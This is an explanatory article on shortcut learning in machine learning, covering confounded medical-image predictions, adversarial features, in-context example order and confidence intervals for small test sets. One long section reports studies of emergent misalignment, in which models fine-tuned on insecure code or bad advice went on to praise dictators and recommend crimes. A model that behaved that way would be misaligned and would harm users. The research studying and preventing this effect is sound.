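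Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* (2024) attributes a model's ability to predict beer drinking from knee X-rays to confounders such as X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical centre. A companion study, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), found that a network could identify the centre with over 95% accuracy. Eating and drinking habits differ from place to place, so knowing the centre helps to predict them.

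The differences between places don't have to be large. Suppose two clinics are the same size, and 60% of patients at the first and 30% at the second avoid beer. Two thirds of all abstainers then attend the first clinic, compared with about 36% of drinkers. A model that recognised only the clinic would have an AUC of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.667 - 0.364) \approx 0.65.$$

Hill and colleagues argue that accuracy is weak evidence for a new medical discovery, because a network can be surprisingly accurate at predicting something from an X-ray that contains no medically meaningful information about it. Anyone who announces that an image reveals an unsuspected trait should therefore have to do much more to rule out confounders. Hill and colleagues don't claim that networks find nothing real in X-rays.

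They also had little success in removing the shortcuts. When they prevented the network from using one, it used another that it had previously ignored. This seems to conflict with *Invisible Shortcuts*, in which suppressing JPEG traces also reduced sensitivity to other traces. However, the camera study suppressed a broad class of fine pixel detail, and its network could recognise the labelled objects by their shapes. The knee network had only shortcuts from which to predict beer drinking.

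### Texture that can be altered invisibly

The signals described so far come from a machine, a person or a clinic. Other fine patterns seem to belong to the photographed objects themselves, yet someone can reverse them without visibly changing the picture. In the example of the two scanners, shifting every pixel by a tenth of a standard deviation in the right direction makes the model classify a typical image from one scanner as an image from the other. An image altered in this way, too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's answer, is called an adversarial example.

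Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that such changes work because they alter features that really do predict the label. For a label $y$ of +1 or −1, a feature $f$ that averages zero over all images is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst change $\delta$ of at most size $\varepsilon$:

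$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but not the second.

To test whether networks learn from such features, the researchers altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph until a trained network classified it as some other class, and then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3% of them correctly when the new classes were random and 43.7% when each class always became the next one on the list, compared with 10% for guessing.

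The 43.7% result is the stronger evidence. In that version, the visible content of every training picture consistently pointed to the wrong answer, so a network that learned from it would have got almost everything wrong on the test. The network must have learned useful information from the alterations instead.

Several researchers replied in the journal *Distill* later that year. Gabriel Goh found that ordinary robust features had leaked into the version with random classes and explained part of its score, but had little effect in the other version. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful, which shows that some adversarial examples are faults of one network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, since they hadn't claimed that every adversarial example comes from a predictive feature.

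Eric Wallace's reply raises more doubt about the interpretation. He trained a network only on unaltered photographs that another network had misclassified, using the wrong answers as labels. The new network still did well above chance on normal test images. A network trained on another's mistakes can therefore pick up much of what the other has learned, which may partly explain the result of the relabelling experiment. In 2023, Li and colleagues found that non-robust features were much less useful to networks trained by other methods, such as those that don't use labels. The usefulness of these features may therefore depend more on the training method than the original paper suggested.

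All the test photographs in the relabelling experiment came from the same collection as the training photographs. The experiment shows that the patterns are not a result of overfitting, but it cannot show whether they come from the animals or from how people took and processed the photographs.

### Sex from the retina and gender from the iris

People sometimes confuse two results about eyes. One is about the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, which a special camera photographs through the pupil. The other is about the iris, the coloured ring at the front, and photographs of it also show the eyelids and lashes.

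Poplin and colleagues at Google reported in 2018 that a network trained on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients could predict sex with an AUC of 0.97. Eye specialists had not known this was possible. Korot and colleagues repeated the finding in 2021 with a different model and tested it on 252 photographs from another hospital. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% overall, but it was 85.4% for healthy eyes and lowest for eyes with disease of the fovea, the small central pit of the retina. This suggests that the fovea matters to the prediction.

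Earlier studies had also reported high accuracy in predicting gender from iris texture. In *Gender-from-Iris or Gender-from-Mascara?* (2017), Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer took account of makeup and made sure that no person's pictures were in both the training and test sets. Iris texture then predicted gender much less accurately. Mascara explained part of the original result, because it makes lashes darker and thicker, and lashes often cover part of the iris. A later study by Kuehlkamp and Bowyer found that most of the information about gender was in the area around the iris, though the iris itself may still carry a weak signal.

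### Tests for an artefact or a discovery

The signal behind an unexpected prediction can come from the body, the instrument or something people do, such as wearing makeup or attending a particular clinic. Accuracy on held-out images doesn't show which source the model used, so researchers have to change one source while keeping the others the same.

Researchers can test whether the signal comes from the machine by running the model on images from a different one. The best test is to image the same people on both machines and check whether the model's predictions agree. Images from another hospital are easier to get but less conclusive, because the same shortcut may exist there. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns of this problem in models that appeared to diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays, many of which had learned from positive and negative images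 from separate collections.

Failure on a new machine isn't conclusive either, because a real feature may look different in its images and the old model may not recognise it. Training a new model on images from that machine can resolve this, provided that the machine is not itself linked to the label. If the trait is visible in the body, the new model should find it too.

Testing a model on images from a new instrument would not reveal that it relies on mascara, because any camera would record the mascara. The test needs a new population, such as women who wear no makeup and men who do. For the knee X-rays, the test would need patients whose drinking habits are unrelated to which clinic they attend.

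Removing the suspected cue is a more direct test. Researchers can cover the lashes and see whether accuracy falls, then show a model only the lashes and see how well it does. Doing both is useful because covering the lashes may have no effect if another cue contains the same information. Training a new model on the covered images also helps, since the old one may fail only because those images look unfamiliar.

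This test works only for cues that someone has thought of and can remove completely. Bender and colleagues corrected every scanner fault they had a method for, and the scanner was still perfectly identifiable. *Mask of Truth* (2025) masked different parts of medical images and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. For glaucoma, an eye disease, accuracy after masking showed no sign of shortcuts. The paper also showed that a model can focus on the right region but use the wrong feature within it.

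An independent mechanism is the strongest evidence for a discovery, because it doesn't depend on the network. For the heart videos, doctors already knew that the size and shape of the heart vary with age and sex. For the retina, Delavari and colleagues looked for a mechanism in 2023 by using attribution maps to form 14 hypotheses about differences between male and female eyes. They tested these by measurement on a separate dataset. Nine showed a significant difference, and five of those replicated on another dataset. Men's retinas, for instance, had longer blood vessels with more branches. The team then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists, who had been at chance level in telling male from female eyes and did significantly better afterwards.

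On this evidence, the network that predicted sex from retinal images found real differences that people had missed, although the five differences may not explain all of its accuracy. Most of the reported gender signal in iris pictures was an artefact. The case of race in X-rays is unresolved. The predictions carried over to new hospitals, but technical settings contribute at least part of the signal, and nobody has established a mechanism.

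## Small fine-tuning sets and large language models

Developers pretrain a large language model on a vast amount of text and then often fine-tune it on a few hundred or a few thousand examples. The model therefore learns the intended change from a small dataset. The examples show how it should answer certain questions, but not how broadly the change should apply.

Suppose every example in a fine-tuning set is a medical question with a harmful answer. "Give bad advice about medicine" and "give bad advice about everything" both fit the data, and more medical questions, whether for training or testing, would not distinguish between them. How the model answers other questions depends on its inductive bias, much of which now comes from pretraining. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes a harmless case in which models fine-tuned on facts from a single century then reasoned as if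 they were living in it, even on unrelated subjects.

### Narrow bad advice and its broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by praising dictators or recommending crimes. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, because an aligned model is one that behaves as its developers and users want. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that the rate of harmful answers depends heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance.

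Fine-tuning on data without code can also cause broad misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes sets of 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers in any one domain had this effect, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) used emergent misalignment to study which solution fine-tuning tends to reach. They introduced datasets that produce it more consistently and with fewer incoherent answers. Three widely used sets contain bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on these sets gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5%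 and 27.3% of questions from other domains, respectively. In most of these studies, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least about 50 for coherence.

In a pre-registered survey conducted before the original result appeared, experts failed to predict the outcome. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, describe the result as highly unexpected. Soligo and colleagues take the experts' failure as a sign of how poorly people understand the inductive biases of language models.

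Betley and colleagues also ran a control that used the same flawed code, but with requests that said it was for teaching security. The broad effect largely disappeared, so what the model learned seems to depend on the intention the examples imply. However, this did not happen when Nadaf repeated the control on Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model from Alibaba. Models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8–5.2% for those trained on the original.

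### A shared direction inside the model

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers called activations. Qwen2.5-14B uses 5,120 of them. A common way to look for misalignment in these numbers is to average them over misaligned answers, average them over aligned answers, and subtract:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{misaligned}} - \bar h_{\text{aligned}}.$$

The result is a direction $v$ in the space of activations. Researchers can add a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model answers and see whether it misbehaves more, or remove each activation's component along $v$ and see whether it misbehaves less. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different datasets converged on the same direction, and that the researchers could use it to control misaligned behaviour. If one direction affects answers on every subject, fine-tuning on a narrow dataset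 that moves the model along it will change all those answers.

The direction is less universal than this suggests. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the average cosine was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical-advice direction from the model fine-tuned on medical advice cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised the rate to 15.28%.

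Li and colleagues attribute much of this to the format of the training data. Data written as code produced, on average, about half as much broad misalignment as the same content written as advice or conversation.

They also measured how far the effect reaches. For each of 822 real chatbot prompts, they took the original model's activations and calculated the distance to the average activation of the training prompts,

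$$1 - \cos(h_{\text{prompt}},\, \bar h_{\text{training}}).$$

The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. This average uses the layer that gave the best result for each model, but many other layers showed the same pattern. For three of the four datasets, the closest prompts were also the most open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer, but open-endedness could not explain the result for insecure code.

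The change in these models' behavior spreads far beyond the training topic but weakens as topics become less similar to it, so "misbehave everywhere" is too strong a description of what they learn.

### The divergence penalty

Soligo and colleagues showed that a model can learn the narrow task without the broad effect if the training objective includes a penalty for departing from the original model:

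$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,p_{\text{original}}).$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual error on the fine-tuning examples and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence, which also appeared in the PAC-Bayes bounds, compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token $y$ after an input $x$:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)}.$$

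The KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the original is zero when both assign the same probabilities to every continuation. If there were only two possible continuations, and fine-tuning raised the probability of the harmful one from 1% to 20%, the divergence would be about 0.43 nats. Training averages the divergence over positions in the text and over a chosen set of inputs.

The choice of inputs matters a great deal. Write $T$ for the task loss of a solution and $K$ for its average divergence. If the general solution has the lower task loss and the higher divergence, the narrow one has the lower total when

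$$\lambda > \frac{T_{\text{narrow}} - T_{\text{general}}}{K_{\text{general}} - K_{\text{narrow}}}.$$

On questions outside the training domain, $K_{\text{general}}$ is large and $K_{\text{narrow}}$ is near zero, so a modest $\lambda$ is enough. On the medical questions, both solutions depart from the original model by similar amounts, so the denominator is small and the penalty mostly discourages the model from learning the task at all. The penalty should therefore measure divergence on inputs from other domains to select the narrow solution.

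In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested the less favourable choice, computing the divergence on the fine-tuning examples, with $\lambda = 0.1$. They measured misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B on both general questions and held-out questions from the training domain.

| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, penalty | Same domain, no penalty | Same domain, penalty |
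|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

Each figure comes from a single run. The penalty cut the broad effect by about 90% and the narrow behaviour by 31–62%, so it partly separated the two. Given the distance result, this may be because a model held close to its starting point changes mainly on the prompts most like its training data.

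The penalty also hindered harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues gave the model algebra problems in which the operation symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols, while fine-tuning with the penalty stayed at 0–1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of. It seems to hinder learning mainly when the right answers contradict what the model already does.

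A low rate on general questions doesn't prove that the broad effect has gone. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which diluting the bad data, or fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, hid the effect from general tests, but it still appeared on prompts that resembled the training data.

### Why the general solution tends to win

Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution achieved lower loss on the training task than the narrow one. Perturbing the general solution also did less damage to what it had learned. Moving the model along the general direction changed its predictions on pretraining text more than moving it along the narrow direction. Kaczér and colleagues add that, in this account, the general solution needs a smaller change to the weights, and the narrow one is fragile. After a little more training without the penalty, the misalignment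 spread again.

The preference for small changes resembles the two-feature example, in which gradient descent started from zero and found the smallest weights that fitted the data. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so a solution close to them has an advantage. The result on pretraining text suggests why the general solution is close to those weights. Distinguishing careful writers from malicious ones helps a model predict text by many kinds of author on any subject, but the model rarely needs a separate distinction for malicious writers on medicine. This is an interpretation, and the comparison includes only narrow solutions found by one method, so better narrow solutions may exist.

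Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a setting in which training favored the narrow solution without any penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, both with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, and with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. The rank of these additions limits how many independent directions the change can have.

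| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | about 0.3% |

The most restricted fine-tuning method had the broadest effect. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank change is too small to build a separate solution for insecure code, so training reuses a direction the model already has. Two of their other results limit this explanation: the effect did not peak at low rank in the 7B and 14B versions of the model, and full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still produced about 22% misaligned answers. The second result suggests that for some data, training reaches the general solution even when it can change every weight.

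*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. In one example, stopping after 8 training steps instead of 40 kept the skill and avoided the misalignment. This order is puzzling, because if the general solution is easier, one might expect it to appear first. The general solution may start early but remain too weak to show in the answers. Nadaf found that the first training step on insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers more than a step on the same code with the educational framing. But the difference was only about 7%, and by a scale-free measure a step on harmless conversation pushed in that direction more strongly than either.

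### Erosion of earlier alignment training

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, offers a different explanation. A base model, which has only been through pretraining, will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and behave well. Giordani proposes that narrow fine-tuning damages this later training, so the base model's old behaviour returns. This explanation does not require the model to represent a general tendency to do harm.

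Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-trained model and one further trained on insecure code. The base and insecure-code models gave similarly high probabilities to the words of an answer that expressed a wish to kill dangerous humans, while the instruction-trained model gave them much lower ones. The insecure-code model's activations resembled the instruction-trained model's in early layers and moved towards the base model's in later ones.

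An appendix to the same paper weakens this evidence by showing that the base and insecure models also gave harmless text higher probabilities than the instruction-trained model did. For truthful answers to general-knowledge questions, the average log-probabilities were −43 for the base model, −34 for the insecure one and −77 for the instruction-trained one. For toxic answers, they were −171, −165 and −235. The instruction-trained model seems to assign lower probabilities to any text that isn't in its own style, so the resemblance between the other two may have little to do with harm.

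Several experiments could distinguish the erosion of earlier training from the strengthening of a general harmful tendency. Harmless fine-tuning also disturbs earlier training, so if erosion were enough, it should cause similar misalignment, but it causes far less. In experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, models fine-tuned on good legal, medical and security advice gave at most 0.3% misaligned answers, compared with 20–26% for models fine-tuned on bad advice.

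A base model is an even better test, because it has no alignment training to erode. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a base model on bad medical advice, 21.25% of its answers were misaligned, almost the same as the 22.12% for the instruction-trained version. With good medical advice, about 1% of answers were misaligned in both versions. However, modern pretraining data may include text written by aligned models, so even a base model may have picked up some alignment.

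Drake and Eberstadt also measured both processes inside the same models. Every fine-tuned version of the instruction-trained model moved back towards the base model by a similar amount, whether it had learned secure or insecure code. Only LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code also moved it in the misalignment direction. Erosion was therefore not enough to make a model broadly misaligned. This test is less independent than the one on the base model, because they estimated the misalignment direction partly from the same LoRA models.

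Two further results fit poorly with erosion. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models whose pretraining had made them better behaved. If training on bad advice returned models to their earlier behaviour, these should have ended up less misaligned than the others, but they were about as misaligned. Erosion should also make models more willing to carry out harmful requests, but Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found no strong sign of this on a standard test, even though their models gave harmful answers to innocent questions.

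Interventions give the most direct evidence for a pre-existing harmful tendency, but that evidence is mixed. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B process the same answers as if a reckless speaker and then a cautious speaker had written them, and extracted the directions that differed. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the extracted directions to the model without fine-tuning it produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But blocking them also eliminated the narrow behaviour, so it may have prevented the model from learning what the fine-tuning data taught. In a related experiment, Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and this raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 24% to 50%.

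On balance, erosion seems to be a side effect of fine-tuning and a poor explanation of the broad misalignment, though most of the evidence comes from the Qwen2.5 family. Other explanations remain. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart. Li and colleagues found that models told to act evil did not show the same distance pattern as fine-tuned models, which is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches a model to an evil character.

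These experiments can contain shortcuts too. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. The good advice seemed to reverse the model's misalignment within 40 examples and to keep the second round of bad advice from bringing it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

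### Examples in the prompt

A user can also teach a language model by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, called in-context learning or few-shot prompting. The examples influence how the model continues the text without changing its weights, but they leave the intended pattern just as undecided as a small fine-tuning set does. With four examples and two labels, one in eight irrelevant yes/no features will by chance either match all four labels or be the opposite of all four.

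The order of the examples in a prompt is one such feature. Suppose a prompt shows two positive film reviews, then two negative ones, and then a new review to classify. The rule "later reviews are negative" fits the four examples as well as any rule about what the reviews say. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues found that reordering the examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. A year later, Lu and colleagues found that some orders gave nearly the best known accuracy on a task, while others were little better than guessing.

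A model may also prefer a label word such as "positive" because the word is more common or because it came last in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues measured this preference by replacing the new review with an empty phrase such as "N/A". They then divided each label's probability for the real review by its probability for the empty phrase. If the model gives "positive" 80% for the empty phrase and 60% for a real review, the corrected scores are 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for positive and 0.4/0.2 = 2 for negative, so the answer changes to negative. This helps only with a preference that stays the same across inputs.

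Whether examples have the correct labels can matter surprisingly little. Min and colleagues showed in 2022 that models kept much of their accuracy when the examples had wrong labels. The models apparently learned which labels and format to use from the examples, while their knowledge of the task came from pretraining. The effect of wrong labels depends on the model, however. Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models were more likely to follow reversed labels.

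These effects persist in newer models. *Order Matters* (2025) cites evidence that the order of the examples can affect accuracy about as much as the choice of examples. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) reviews studies in which models answering multiple-choice questions were biased toward certain positions, letters or symbols, and the biases differed between models. A prompt tuned for one model may therefore fail on another. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the best order often doesn't transfer between models, but that long-context models given hundreds of examples are much less sensitive to order. This would be expected if many of the shortcuts are chance coincidences.

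Other order effects come from the architecture, and more examples would not necessarily remove them. Most language models use causal attention, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) studied multiple-choice questions about a passage. If the answer options come before the passage, the model's representations of the options cannot take the passage into account, although the final answer can still draw on both. Putting the passage first avoids this problem.

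Telling a model to ignore the order of its examples may not be enough. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes an experiment by Youn and colleagues in which prompting and formatting could not reliably make a model's answers independent of order, so the researchers had to change how the model represents position. A user who cannot change the model can run the same examples in several orders and compare the answers. Four examples have only 24 possible orders, but eight have 40,320, so in practice the user tests a random sample.

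## What accuracy on a small test set can and cannot show

### Error bars on 50 cases

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on examples held out from training. When a dataset is small, the test set is even smaller, because any example kept for testing can't be used for training. If a model gets 45 of 50 test cases right, its measured accuracy is 90%, but another 50 cases from the same source would probably give a different figure.

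A confidence interval shows how far off the measured figure could plausibly be. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy $p$ that is close enough to the measured accuracy $\hat p$, given the luck one expects with $n$ cases:

$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Solving for $p$ gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

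For 45 out of 50, it runs from about 79% to 96%. With 450 out of 500 it would run from 87% to 92%.

The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which describes averages over many cases, so it is unreliable when there are few. If the model gets all 50 cases right, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if no error were possible, while the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that CLT-based intervals contain the true value less often than they should on small test sets, and considers the Wilson interval as one alternative.

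Small test sets are even less reliable for ranking models. Suppose a second model gets 42 of the same 50 cases right. There might be five cases that only the better-scoring model got right and two that only the other did. If the models were equally good, each of those seven cases would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least as uneven as five to two would happen 45% of the time.

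### Cross-validation and choosing a model

Cross-validation uses every example for both training and testing. In five-fold cross-validation, a researcher with 250 examples divides them into five folds of 50, trains a model on four folds and tests it on the remaining one. The researcher repeats this until each fold has been the test set, then averages the five scores.

The 250 test results from five-fold cross-validation are correlated. Any two of the five training sets share 150 of their 200 examples, so a few odd examples can affect most of the models at once, and each example is a test case for one model and training material for the other four. The usual interval for 225 correct answers out of 250, 86% to 93%, treats the results as independent. *Cross-validation* (2021) shows that such intervals are too narrow because they ignore the correlation. In difficult cases they miss the true error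 two to three times as often as they should, so a 95% interval would miss it 10–15% of the time. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020) derives intervals that become exact as the sample grows, provided that the learning method is sufficiently stable. With a large network and 250 examples, it is not safe to assume that the sample is large enough or the method stable enough.

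When a model is chosen for its high cross-validation score, that score tends to overestimate its accuracy on new data. For example, if the labels of 50 examples are coin tosses, no model can do better than 50% on new data. But if a researcher tries 100 combinations of settings and the scores vary independently, the best cross-validation score will be about 68%. In practice, models trained with different settings tend to make similar errors, which reduces the effect, but the best score is still partly due to luck.

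Nested cross-validation separates choosing the settings from testing the model. The researcher sets one outer fold aside and runs a complete cross-validation on the other examples to choose the settings. The researcher then trains a model with those settings on the same examples and scores it on the outer fold. After repeating this for every outer fold, the researcher averages the scores to estimate how well the whole procedure works, including the selection. For the coin-toss labels, the average would be near 50%. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 100 settings, the selection alone takes 2,500 training runs.

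*Cross-validation* (2021) uses the somewhat confusing name "nested cross-validation" for a method that widens the interval to allow for the correlation between folds. *Is K-fold cross validation the best model selection method for Machine Learning?* (2024) tested nested cross-validation intervals on small samples. They contained the true error more often than the usual intervals did, but they varied a lot and were wider than necessary.

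Every step that uses the labels has to be repeated for each fold, using only the training examples. In the earlier example of 10,000 coin-toss features and 20 examples, about four features match or reverse at least 90% of the labels. If a researcher picks one of these using all 20 examples before dividing the examples into folds, the cross-validated accuracy will be about 90%, even though the feature is noise.

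Nested cross-validation still cannot detect a confounder such as the hospital's metal marker, which predicts the label in every fold.

### Shared patients and laboratories

Images of the same patient can end up in both the training and test sets, as neighbouring video frames can. In the first version of a 2017 paper, Andrew Ng's group at Stanford randomly split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients to train and test a network that detects pneumonia. A reader asked whether the network could have memorised the patients' anatomy. If a patient has four images and 80% of all images are randomly assigned to training, a test image of that patient has a 99.2% chance of having at least one of the other three in the training set.

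The remedy is to split the data by patient, so that all of a patient's images are in either the training set or the test set. Leakage is not rare, and in 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan counted at least 294 publications in 17 fields affected by some form of it.

Related images also make the error bars too narrow. If each patient contributes $m$ images and the model's results on two images of the same patient have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ images are worth about

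$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Fifty images from ten patients, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 17. At 90% accuracy, the Wilson interval then runs from roughly 68% to 97%.

Splitting the data by patient does not reveal a shortcut that all the patients of one hospital share. To detect that kind of shortcut, researchers train on data from every hospital or laboratory except one, then test on data from the one they left out.

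Laboratories can get different results even when they try to do the same thing. In July 2026, Selin Bac and colleagues published a catalyst study in *Nature Catalysis* involving four groups, at SLAC, Penn State, Stanford and the University of California, Santa Barbara. According to *For AI to drive science discoveries, highly reproducible data is key* (Zandonella, 2026), the groups had agreed on a protocol beforehand and were surprised to get different amounts of carbon monoxide and of methane, an unwanted by-product. One of the largest causes of the differences was how hard each laboratory shook or stirred the mixture.

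A co-author quoted by Penn State said this was the first such comparison to quantify the uncertainty between laboratories in heterogeneous catalysis, where the catalyst and the reactants are in different phases. The groups got more consistent results after standardising their methods further, and they recommend more uniform reactors, operating protocols and experimental conditions.

Standardisation removes a possible confounder but also makes the held-out laboratory an easier test. If all four laboratories now stir in the same way, a model that does well on the held-out one may still fail at a fifth that stirs differently. Holding out one laboratory at a time also gives only four scores, however many experiments each laboratory runs, and that is very little evidence about laboratories in general.

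### An average that hides the shortcut

Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases. In 950 of them the shortcut and the intended cue agree, and the model gets 98% right. The other 50 are counterexamples, and it gets 20% right. Its overall accuracy is

$$\frac{950 \times 0.98 + 50 \times 0.20}{1{,}000} = 94.1\%.$$

A model that used the intended cue and got 92% right in both groups would score lower on the test set. But if counterexamples made up half the cases in actual use, its accuracy would stay at 92%, while the first model's would fall to 59%.

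Worst-group accuracy makes this failure visible. Researchers sort the test cases into groups by label and shortcut together, calculate the accuracy $A_g$ in each group $g$, and report the lowest:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \min_g A_g.$$

If the counterexamples are treated as a single group, the worst-group accuracy is 20%. With only 50 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 33%. That is enough to show that the model fails on counterexamples, but not enough to distinguish two remedies with moderately different effects. But with two labels and a shortcut that is either present or absent, the counterexamples form two groups, such as sick patients without the marker and healthy patients with it. If each group has 25 cases, an accuracy of 20% in one of them has a 95% interval from 9% to 39%.

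The lowest of several measured group accuracies also tends to be too low, much as the best result from 100 settings tends to be too high. If a model is truly 80% accurate in each of four groups of 25 cases, its lowest measured accuracy will average about 72%. If 5% of cases are counterexamples, a test set of 50 will typically contain two or three, and about one such test set in 13 will contain none.

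A high worst-group accuracy shows that the model does not depend heavily on the shortcut used to define the groups, but the model may still depend on other shortcuts.

### Cancer biomarkers predicted through other biomarkers

In a 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, researchers at the University of Warwick and their collaborators examined such groups in cancer pathology. Many teams have trained networks to predict molecular biomarkers, such as gene mutations that help determine treatment, from ordinary microscope slides of stained tissue. If this worked well enough, it could be a cheaper substitute for molecular tests. The researchers compared several leading methods using data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer.

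The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) reports that the researchers compared these models with an ideal model that would predict a biomarker only from that biomarker's own effects on tissue. Biomarkers often occur together or exclude each other, so a model can recognise one and use it to predict another. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* gives the example of mutations in the gene BRAF, which often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair. A network that recognises the effects of MSI can appear to recognise BRAF mutations.

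An invented example shows how far this can go. Say that 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and that half of these have a BRAF mutation, compared with 5% of the other 800. A model that detects MSI perfectly and knows nothing else about BRAF gives its higher score to 100 of the 140 tumours with the mutation and to 100 of the 860 without it. Its AUC for BRAF is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{100}{140} - \tfrac{100}{860}\right) \approx 0.80.$$

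Among the tumours with MSI, however, all the scores are the same and the AUC is exactly 0.5.

The Warwick team tested real models this way, dividing patients into groups that shared a related factor. Accuracy often fell substantially within these groups, for instance among tumours with MSI or among high-grade breast cancers. Models that predicted MSI in colorectal cancer also did worse within groups defined by linked molecular features. Accuracy fell similarly when the team grouped patients by tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks, or by the overall number of mutations.

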